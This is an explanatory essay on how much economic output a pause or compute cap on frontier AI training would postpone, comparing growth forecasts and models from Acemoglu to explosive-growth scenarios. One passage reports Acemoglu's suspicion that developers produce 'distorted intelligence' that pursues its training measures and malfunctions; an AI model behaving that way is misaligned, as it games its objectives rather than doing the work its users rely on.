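# How much economic growth would be lost by delaying transformative AI

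## What a delay postpones and how growth is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people now do. Some researchers want governments or companies to slow its arrival by halting or limiting the training of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, until methods for controlling them improve. This would also postpone whatever extra output those models would have made possible. If frontier training stopped for a year, how much output would the world lose?

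A pause in AI development can postpone only the growth that AI would have produced, so any estimate of the loss depends on forecasts of that growth. These forecasts range from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year, from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, to growth of 30 percent a year, from a model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Both figures appear in a table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025). Estimates of the growth lost to a pause are much harder to find. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, wrote that he had not seen great analysis of the question. Anyone who wants a figure has to build it from growth forecasts that economists made for other purposes.

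### What a pause or a cap would stop

A pause stops the training of more capable models for a time. A small one is under way. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.)

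A cap limits the computing power that developers may use for training. Most proposals state the limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to research on new capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period in which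 AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

A cap does not necessarily stop progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that models would keep improving even under a limit below current practice, because training data and algorithms also improve. Models already released would also remain in use. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, bans training above a threshold but still lets people run existing systems. A pause or cap therefore postpones only the growth that the withheld models would have brought, which is less than the total growth from AI.

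### Output, productivity and the no-AI path

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so inflation does not count as growth. All growth rates here are real. GDP can rise because more people work, because they have more equipment, or because they produce more with the same hours and equipment. Economists use two measures of productivity to distinguish these causes. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, where capital includes machines, buildings and software.

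*What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), uses trench digging to show how far the two measures can diverge. Alice's firm digs a mile of trench a day with ten workers. Bob's firm digs a mile a day with two workers and an excavator, so its labor productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms use the same total inputs and have equal total factor productivity (TFP). Carlos's firm also has two workers and an excavator, but it digs a mile and a half a day. Its TFP is 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because Carlos schedules or trains his workers better.

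A rise in TFP usually brings a larger rise in labor productivity. When the same inputs yield more, new equipment earns a higher return, so firms buy more of it and each worker has more to work with. In BLS accounting, labor productivity growth is the sum of TFP growth and the contribution of extra capital per worker. The gap between the two measures is large enough to confuse comparisons between forecasts. In one set of OECD forecasts, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth.

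Cunningham's table lists different measures in a single column headed "annual excess growth". Acemoglu's 0.07 is growth in TFP, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 is growth in labor productivity, and Epoch AI's 30 is growth in world output. The two highest entries (18 and 30) also appear to be total growth rates rather than additions to growth, in which case each overstates excess growth by two or three points. These differences are far too small to explain the several-hundredfold range in the table, but they matter a good deal when two forecasts differ by half a point.

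Excess growth means growth above the no-AI path, the path output would follow without further gains from AI. The usual assumption for the United States is growth of about 2 percent a year on this path. This assumption has a historical basis. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, estimate that American GDP per person has grown about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression. That rate is enough to multiply income per person about eighteenfold by 2024.

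Official projections are a little lower. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. That forecast already factors in faster productivity growth from generative AI, so it doesn't show how the economy would grow without AI.

Growth without AI might be lower than 2 percent. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived without any apparent change in America's long-run growth rate. Perhaps, as the blog Conversable Economist (2026) suggests, the country needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If AI is the next such invention, growth would fall below 2 percent without it, and a delay would reduce output even if AI never raised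 growth above its old trend. This is hard to settle because nobody can observe the path without AI. Whether that path is 2 percent or 1.5 hardly matters for a forecast of 20 percent growth, but it matters more than the forecast itself if AI is expected to add only a tenth of a point.

### Rates, totals and compounding

An increase in growth from 2 percent to 3 percent can be described as a rise of one percentage point or a rise of 50 percent. The economist Matt Clancy uses the second measure in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, where he calculates the value of a "5 percent" boost to the rate of progress, meaning growth of 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent.

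Ten-year totals are also easy to mistake for yearly rates. Acemoglu's forecast appears both as a 0.71 percent gain in TFP over a decade and as a gain of 0.07 percent a year. Fortune (2026) reported CBO's estimate as AI leaving American output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be, while AEI, a Washington think tank, described the same estimate as a boost of 0.1 percentage points. The first figure is the ten-year total and the second is the yearly rate. Comparing Fortune's 1 percent with Epoch AI's 30 percent a year would understate the ratio between the two forecasts tenfold.

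Multiplying an annual growth rate by ten gives roughly the growth over a decade when the rate is low, but it underestimates growth at high rates because each year's growth builds on the last. Ten years of 30 percent annual growth make an economy almost fourteen times as large, while simple addition would give four times. The table applies the same compounding to longer periods.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
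|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), uses two of these rates as examples. They advise anyone with a view on AI and growth to decide first how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then convert the answer to a yearly rate. Being twice as rich by 2041 takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, though it sounds like a bold prediction. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the economy ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30, which raises the question of what all the output would consist of and who would buy it.

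Growth is also unlikely to reach its new rate immediately. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires growth of a little over 6 percent a year for the remaining ten years.

Moll and Imas bet that most people, asked in this way, would arrive at much lower growth rates than if asked for a rate directly. They have no survey to support this, and they make the bet while arguing that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. But the arithmetic is neutral, since anyone who expects the world to be ten times richer by 2041 can say so and accept the 16.6 percent. The exercise helps people who name a double-digit rate without noticing what it adds up to.

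### Gains that come once and gains that continue

A level effect raises output once, after which growth returns to its old rate. In Clancy's example, growth is 2.1 percent for one year and then 2 percent again, and output stays 0.1 percent above its old path permanently. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. If growth stays at 2.1 percent indefinitely, output is 0.1 percent above the old path after one year, 1 percent after ten and 5 percent after fifty.

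Many forecasts that look like growth effects are level effects spread over several years. Wynne and Derr sketch a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. If the boost then ends, the result is a one-time gain of about 3 percent. Forecasts for "the next ten years" often don't specify what happens in year eleven, which matters for estimating the loss from a delay. By Cunningham's account, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek were unusually explicit about this in 2023. They separated an 18 percent lift over ten years from a permanent extra percentage point of growth due to faster innovation. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline.

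### How a delay moves the path

On a graph of output over time, the path with AI climbs above the no-AI path once the gains from AI begin. A one-year delay moves those gains one year later but leaves the no-AI path unchanged, since the population still grows and other technologies still improve. The loss in any given year is the gap between the original AI path and the delayed one, and the cost per year of delay is the sum of those gaps. It doesn't include growth that would happen without AI. If output would have grown 3 percent with AI and grows 2 percent without it, the delay costs about 1 percent of output in that year, not 3.

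How long a delayed economy stays behind depends on whether AI raises the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent in total, one point a year for ten years. An economy that starts a year late runs about 1 percent behind for those ten years, then catches up when the last of the gain arrives. If AI instead permanently raises annual growth from 2 to 3 percent, an economy that makes the change a year late remains about 1 percent smaller for good, and the amount lost each year grows with the economy.

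The policy researcher Séb Krier (2026) applied Clancy's calculation to proposals for pausing AI. He argued that the lost value accumulates, more people stay in absolute poverty, and others die waiting for medical advances, so any delay needs a strong justification. But in Clancy's calculation, the slower economy never gets the extra 0.1 percent. A pause causes that kind of permanent loss if AI raises the pace of progress itself, but if AI brings a one-time increase in output, the pause postpones the increase, and the yearly loss ends once the increase is complete. The deaths in the meantime are a loss in either case.

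Assuming that a one-year delay shifts the whole path by exactly one year is also a simplification. In the model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab resumes with more than it had before. The next milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause, but later milestones are delayed by less.

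## The view that AI brings a one-time gain of modest or middling size

Many economists expect AI to have only a level effect. In their view, AI makes a limited set of tasks cheaper, firms adopt it where it is profitable over a decade or more, and then it stops adding to growth. Their estimates of the total gain range from under 1 percent of output to about 15 percent. Most of these estimates use the same short formula, so readers can see exactly which inputs differ.

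### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied it to AI. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of all costs in an economy, and new software makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The same output now costs 1 percent less to produce, so TFP is about 1 percent higher. When many tasks become cheaper at once, the gains add up:

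TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the proportional cost saving on that task)

Cheaper bookkeeping would also move some bookkeepers to other work, change prices, and slightly alter the mix of goods customers buy. If the change is small, Hulten's theorem lets economists ignore these effects and count only the direct saving. In a competitive economy, people and machines already work roughly where they are worth most, so shifting a few of them to other tasks adds almost nothing to output. The theorem also requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output.

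AI can lower the cost of a task by replacing a worker or by helping that worker finish sooner, and the formula treats both the same way. The gain depends heavily on how much of the economy the affected tasks make up. Even a huge improvement in a task that makes up half a percent of the economy yields a gain of at most about half a percent. Acemoglu values the formula because it requires anyone who forecasts a large gain to name the large part of the economy it will come from.

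### Acemoglu's estimate

To estimate how much of the economy AI could affect, Acemoglu used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 rate how much of each of more than 19,000 tasks in O\*NET, a US database of occupations, a language model could do with help from software that developers might build around it. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of the activities in it. Exposed tasks made up 20 percent of American work, weighted by wages.

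A task is exposed if AI could do it, but using AI may cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied costs for computer vision, software that interprets images, and estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed vision tasks within ten years. Acemoglu applied the same share to every kind of exposed task, so AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of the economy within a decade.

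Acemoglu based his estimate of the savings on two studies. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing jobs, such as press releases, and found that those with ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found that staff at a customer-service company resolved requests about 14 percent faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu treated the average of the two figures, 27 percent, as the saving in labor costs. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries where exposed tasks are common, so the saving in total costs is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.

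Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so AI raises TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years, or a little under 0.07 percentage points a year.

The estimated gain stays modest even if AI saves more on each task. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant, finished a task 55.8 percent faster. Acemoglu left this result out of his main estimate because the task was narrow and the tool had been trained on a lot of similar code. Including it raises the ten-year gain to 0.89 percent. Even if AI did all the affected work at no cost, the gain would be only about 2.5 percent (0.046 × 0.535). Acemoglu writes that only a larger share of affected tasks would change his result much.

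He also thinks that 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task easy if it has a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, such as boiling an egg or checking the identity of someone locked out of an account. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because many causes interact and there is no large record of confirmed diagnoses. A model that learns from what doctors do in such cases will tend to perform like the average doctor, which limits the savings.

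Acemoglu classified about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy. For the hard remainder, he assumed labor savings of 7 percent, half the figure from the customer-service study. This lowers the ten-year TFP gain to 0.53 percent. The 7 percent is admittedly a guess, but it has little effect on the result. If AI saved no labor on the hard tasks, the gain would still be almost 0.5 percent.

The April 2024 working paper put these figures at 0.71 percent, and about 0.55 percent after the adjustment for hard tasks, while the published paper has 0.66 and 0.53 percent. Cunningham pairs 0.71 from the working paper with 0.53 from the published one. The estimates probably changed because the published paper uses a different value for labor's share of costs. Its value of 53.5 percent reflects the industries where exposed tasks are common, while the average for the whole economy is nearer 57 percent.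 Putting 57 percent into the formula gives 0.71 again.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. Assuming that capital grows in proportion to output, Acemoglu divides the TFP gains of 0.53 and 0.66 percent by labor's share of private business income, 0.57, to get GDP gains of 0.93 and 1.16 percent over ten years. If firms instead invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation technologies, GDP rises by 1.4 to 1.56 percent. He treats this range as an upper bound because it assumes that firms complete all the investment within the decade without raising the price of capital. It also overstates the benefit to consumers, who give up some consumption to pay for the extra machines.

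Some of the extra GDP might leave people worse off. Acemoglu cites a study of college students who valued a month of TikTok or Instagram at $53 on average, yet would have paid $19 to get everyone they knew off the platform. He combined this with the revenues of social media and digital advertising and with spending on cyberattacks and defenses against them. By this very speculative calculation, AI could appear to add 2 percent to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption. An estimate of the output lost to a delay would count that 2 percent as a loss.

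### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points of TFP a year, about ten times his estimate. The MIT Stone Center's web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers and has a calculator for trying other inputs. The last column of the table starts from Acemoglu's estimate and replaces one of his inputs at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

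| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of these that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four together | 0.66% gain | 6.8% gain | |

The share of tasks exposed to AI affects the result most. Together with the share of those tasks that are profitable to automate, it determines how much of the economy AI affects within ten years, which is 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's estimate and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's. This gap accounts for a factor of 6.5 in the tenfold difference between their results.

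Much of the disagreement about exposure is over definitions. Goldman Sachs counted two-thirds of American jobs as exposed "to some degree". The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, counted only jobs in which AI could automate at least half of the tasks and got about 40 percent. Acemoglu applied his cutoff of one half within each task and got 20 percent. A wider definition usually includes work of which AI can do only a small part, and the savings on such work should be smaller. Yet Aghion and Bunel assume both wider exposure and larger savings. By Cunningham's account, they support the larger savings with evidence from workers whose productivity gain was 14 percent in their first month with an AI assistant and settled at about 25 percent after three months. An average over the early months would therefore understate the lasting effect.

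The evidence for the profitable share is weaker. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and a study of Europe by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) all use 23 percent, a figure from Svanberg's work on computer vision. Acemoglu admits that extending it to writing, programming and other office work is "not an innocuous step", and says he had no other source. If the true share for language models is 50 percent, all three forecasts are too low, so their agreement is weak evidence that the gain is small.

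Alex Arnon's 2025 forecast for Penn Wharton is the clearest example of a one-time gain. Arnon multiplies the 40 percent of GDP that AI could substantially affect by the 23 percent, so AI changes about a tenth of the economy. Arnon assumes that labor savings rise from 25 to 40 percent over the following decades and that adoption follows the pattern of earlier technologies. In Cunningham's summary, AI leaves GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. If this is right, each year's loss from a delay will also shrink after the early 2030s, as the delayed economy catches up.

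Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), at the OECD, forecast that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth, which is between the forecasts of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel. They assume savings of 30 percent on affected tasks, close to Acemoglu's 27, but also model how industries buy from one another. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for example, every industry that pays accountants gains too. However, as prices fall in the industries AI helps most, the industries it helps least become a larger share of GDP, which lowers average productivity growth. In 2025 the OECD team extended the work to all the G7 economies. They projected gains in labor productivity growth of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries with large finance and technology sectors, such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50 percent less in several of the others.

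The 18 percent gain that Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek projected in 2023 also comes from simple multiplication. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy. They also assumed that AI spreads to all cognitive work within ten years, and they made no allowance for tasks that are unprofitable to automate.

Korinek, Jones and three colleagues (2026) tried three sets of inputs for the period to 2030. In the modest case, AI affects 20 percent of tasks, people use it in 20 percent of the instances where they could, and TFP rises 0.7 percent in six years. In the extreme case, AI affects half of all tasks, people use it in 60 percent of the instances where they could, and it cuts costs by a little more than half. TFP rises 13.4 percent in six years, which MIT Stone Center converts to 2.1 percentage points a year.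 So Hulten's theorem does not by itself imply a modest gain. The theorem requires small changes, but applying it to these larger ones causes little error. Multiplying the extreme inputs gives 14.4 percent, one point more than the fuller model.

### Electricity and information technology as guides

In their other method, which needs no data on tasks, Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by as much as it rose during an earlier wave of technology. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, according to Cunningham, and by 0.8 points during the spread of digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s. If AI brought an increase in this range for ten years, output would end up between 8 and 14 percent higher.

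A comparison with history covers all the effects of the earlier technology, including new products and new ways of organizing work. Acemoglu's calculation covers only savings on tasks people already do, so it is not surprising that the historical figures are higher. But those figures depend heavily on the choice of precedent. Electricity and computing are famous because they succeeded, and two such cases are not enough to estimate how likely AI is to have similar success.

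The history of computing since the 1970s also supports the idea that such gains come once. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, says the price of computing has fallen so far that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Computers brought some years of fast growth around 2000 but did not change the long-run growth rate. Someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted a lasting acceleration.

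Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, assumed that AI could handle 13 of the 39 types of work activity in O\*NET, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. They expected AI to replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which made up 7 percent of American employment. They expected it to assist another 63 percent of workers and to leave 30 percent unaffected, mostly people who work outdoors or do physical labor. From this they projected that labor productivity would grow just under 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, a total gain of about 15 percent. They noted that the electric motor and the personal computer had each brought a boost of roughly that size.

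The gap between the Goldman Sachs estimate and Aghion and Bunel's is smaller than it looks, because Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points refer to labor productivity and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 refers to TFP. Aghion and Bunel estimate that a TFP gain eventually raises labor productivity by about one and a half times as much, which turns their 0.68 into about one point. Other forecasts add no independent support for the higher number. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, projected that AI would leave GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, but they assumed the underlying 1.5 points of productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and his coauthors.

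The ten years in Goldman Sachs's estimate begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI. In the historical cases that Briggs and Kodnani examined, the productivity boom started about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses were using the technology. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took around 30 years to noticeably raise productivity, yet their estimate of 1.3 points starts in 2024. Acemoglu cites research on digital technology in which productivity stays flat for at least 20 years while firms reorganize. If the AI boom came about 20 years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would begin in the early 2040s.

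History therefore suggests a middling gain that arrives late. AI may well spread faster than electricity did, since nobody has to rewire a factory to use it, and ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. But redesigning a hospital's or an insurer's work around AI takes years, far longer than opening an account. Anyone who expects AI to bring a boom as large as electricity's without the same delay needs to explain why.

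### Forecasts about the AI of 2023

Most of these estimates are based on AI as it was when they were made. Goldman Sachs published its estimate in March 2023. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and GitHub Copilot ran on a version of GPT-3. In all three experiments, a person stayed in charge of the job and used the tool for help. None of them tested anything like the agents companies now sell, which are programs that carry out many steps of a job on their own. Acemoglu told *MIT Technology Review* that marketing agents as replacements for people is "a losing proposition" and that developers should design them to improve what people can do. This advice about how to build AI does not update the 27 percent.

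Critics object that studies of this kind project ten years ahead while holding AI's abilities near their 2023 level. Acemoglu's definition of his estimate gives this objection some support, because the 0.66 percent is the gain compared with a world without "the current suite of AI and computer vision advances", meaning the suite of 2024. A pause would withhold later models, and the estimate includes their effects only to the extent that its inputs anticipate them.

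Acemoglu's estimate allows for some progress in AI. He used a rating of tasks by Eloundou and colleagues that was based partly on what a hypothetical, better-equipped language model could do. He did not use their broader rating, which covers everything such a model might eventually do, because he thought that unlikely in the near future. His figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate is also a ten-year projection. If computer vision became 10 percent cheaper every year, that share would rise to 30 percent and the TFP gain to about 0.9 percent. He considers that rate of decline aggressive because programming and data also cost money.

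He made no such allowance for savings per task. He defends the 27 percent by comparing it with industrial robots, which experts estimate save about 30 percent of labor costs. The comparison is reasonable for a tool that takes over part of a job. It is weaker for software that completes the job and costs a few dollars to run, although the calculation for free labor shows that even this would add little if AI reached only 4.6 percent of the economy. The objection is strongest when it concerns how much of the economy AI reaches, because the exposed share and the profitable share affect the result most. A model that can do more kinds of work raises the exposed share, and a more reliable one raises the profitable share.

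*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the working paper, argues that it omits the most important ways AI could affect the economy while presenting itself as an account of the whole effect. Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity: automating tasks, helping workers with tasks they still do, improving machines that already do a task, and creating new tasks. He estimates the gains from only the first two. He also leaves out the possibility that AI transforms scientific research, which the critique says he dismisses in a single sentence.

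That criticism is largely fair. Acemoglu leaves out machines that already do a task on the grounds that language models affect different work from what robots and earlier software took over. He also writes that large-scale scientific advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", but this was a judgment from 2024, and nothing in his model supports it. He calls 0.66 percent an upper bound, but it can only be an upper bound on the gains from the two channels he measured. The economist David Hémous, who discussed the paper (2025) for the journal that published it, also emphasized how uncertain any forecast is when nobody knows how fast the technology will spread or how much it will contribute to innovation.

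Some of the other forecasters acknowledge these limits. The IMF's economists, who used inputs close to Acemoglu's, projected a gain of about 1 percent for Europe over five years. They looked no further ahead because the framework does not capture longer-term transformation. Penn Wharton advises "considerable caution" because its model excludes new products, new tasks and improvements in quality. These are sensible ways to use the formula, but they mean that a small estimate for 2030 or 2035 is weak evidence about the gain by 2050.

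In 2026, after two more years of rapid progress in AI, Acemoglu still expected it to have a small effect, though he put more weight on how slowly organizations change. His July essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026) carried in Chinese, calls current models' achievements in programming and radiology impressive. He argues that these results come from settings with clear information and well-defined tasks, and that automating whole jobs takes a reliability and generality that AI is far from having. He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely in the next ten years. His 2024 paper estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks, which is a different measure from work taken over completely.

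Acemoglu uses speech recognition as an example of how a technical success can fail to spread. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program, reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers gained almost nothing from it over the next two decades, because the company changed hands, the product was aimed at the wrong market, and the software worked badly with other programs. He sees the same lack of good applications in AI today. However, one product's history is weak evidence about a technology as general as AI, and better models may remove some of the obstacles, for instance by writing the missing software.

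In October 2026 Acemoglu debated AI with the economist Joshua Gans on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects their posts. Acemoglu had "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities and called AI potentially "very important and transformative". But he suspected that developers were producing "distorted intelligence", systems that pursue the measures used in their training and become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. If he is right, unreliability will keep limiting how much work firms hand over to AI.

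His two reasons for expecting slow gains have different implications for a pause. If AI spreads slowly because firms need years to reorganize, they will still be absorbing today's models while training is paused, and the pause will reduce output only slightly. But if the reason is that the models are unreliable, the pause could delay the improvements firms are waiting for.

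## The view that AI could bring double-digit or explosive growth

The forecasts of a one-time gain estimate how much AI could reduce the cost of the work people do today. Other researchers consider what would happen if machines could do all of that work. An economy could then expand its workforce by building more machines, and growth might rise to 10, 20 or even 30 percent a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the term "explosive growth" for growth of world output above 30 percent a year, the threshold used here. At 30 percent, output doubles about every two years and eight months.

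Such rates come out of ordinary growth models after a single change, which is to let machines count as labor.

### Why capital alone cannot sustain growth

Economists often describe production with a formula called the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital and labor together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), because additional capital helps each worker less, as a second laptop helps much less than the first.

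In a simple example, an economy with 100 workers and 300 units of capital produces 100 units of output a year. It invests a fifth of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. In the first year it builds 20 units of capital and loses 15, so capital grows by 5. But wear grows as fast as capital, while output grows more slowly. By the time capital reaches about 452 units, output is 113, and all 22.6 units of annual investment go to replacing worn-out capital. Growth stops there unless technology improves or the number of workers rises, and the economy cannot use its extra output to add workers.

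Now suppose firms can buy machine workers that do everything a person does. L becomes people plus machines, so investment can increase both capital and labor. The returns to investment no longer diminish, because each new machine comes with new workers to use it. Once machine workers far outnumber people, the economy settles at a steady growth rate that depends on how much it invests and on what a machine worker costs. With the numbers above, and with machine workers also wearing out at 5 percent a year, the fastest possible rate is:

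growth per year = 7.8% × (1 / price)^0.7 − 5%

The price is measured in years of a human worker's output, so a price of 0.5 means a machine worker costs what a person produces in six months.

| Price of a machine worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year of a person's output | 2.8% |
| 6 months | 7.7% |
| 2.4 months | 19% |
| 1.2 months | 34% |

Technology never improves in this example. The same economy without machine workers would stop growing altogether.

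### What a machine worker might cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, did a similar calculation in dollars. They used an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second and found that chips with that capacity cost about $15,000. If software could use the chips as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, and if people saved at least 20 percent of output, the economy in their model would grow more than 30 percent a year. Many Western countries have saved that much, and several in East Asia have saved far more.

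The weakest number is the estimate of the brain's computing power. A higher estimate, 10^16 operations a second, raises the price to $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth then looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Their formula would give growth of about 6 percent a year, before accounting for wear. But they expected the cost of computing to halve roughly every two and a half years, which would reduce it to a sixteenth after a decade. They also left out robots. An industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000 in the source they cite, and if every AI worker needed one at that price, growth would fall to about 7 percent. Only physical work needs a robot, though, and mass production should lower the price.

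A shortage of ordinary equipment may be a bigger problem. Growth in this model is fastest when 30 percent of investment goes to capital other than AI workers, which gives each $15,000 AI worker about $6,400 of other capital. By the paper's figures, the American economy has about $424,000 of capital per worker. The model reaches 30 percent growth by adding huge numbers of cheap AI workers with very little capital each. If each AI worker instead needed as much capital as a person has now, growth in the 100-worker economy would be at most about 1.7 percent a year, however cheap the AI workers were.

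The truth probably lies between these cases. Software can review contracts without an office, but it needs a steelworks to make steel. The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. This elasticity measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, which would make cheap labor a poorer replacement for equipment than their formula implies.

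They also answer Moll and Imas's question about what the extra output would consist of. Doubling a population can double output without making anyone richer. Machine workers don't consume, so their output would have to raise consumption per person, which might be harder than producing more of the same for more people. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bringing everyone in a country up to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology. This would absorb the extra output for a few decades, assuming the income from the machines reaches people who want to spend it.

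### The argument from history

Davidson's report adds a historical reason to take the mechanism seriously. For most of the past 10,000 years, labor grew with output, because more food supported more people, whose ideas raised output again. World growth passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output no longer led to more workers, and growth per person at the technological frontier settled near 2 percent. Machine workers would restore the link from output to labor.

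A simple curve fitted to this history projects infinite world output by 2047. Davidson uses the long record to argue that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another acceleration, and doesn't treat the 2047 date as a forecast. His argument is fair but limited, because the figures for early periods are rough and researchers dispute how well such curves fit them. The earlier accelerations also took centuries or millennia.

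According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. He wrote in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and thought growth could also stagnate as populations stopped growing and new ideas became harder to find. The economists in a survey he consulted were far more skeptical. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in world output per person would average below 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey showed them twentieth-century data and did not mention advanced AI.

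### Models of full automation

Davidson's account relies partly on AI speeding up research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theoretical literature and concluded that automating production would be enough without it. In their simplest case, machines replace people perfectly:

Y = A × K + B × L

A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays constant, output grows at a steady rate, which is high unless A or the saving rate is very low. If machines also become better at building machines, growth accelerates, so the stock of robots could, for example, double in one year and triple in the next. People might save less as they grew richer, but under the usual assumptions about saving, their saving would not fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

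Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation does not need a breakthrough that makes robots cheap. If machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. So a regime of rapid growth will probably arrive at some point, even if AI progress is slow. They give no date or probability for it.

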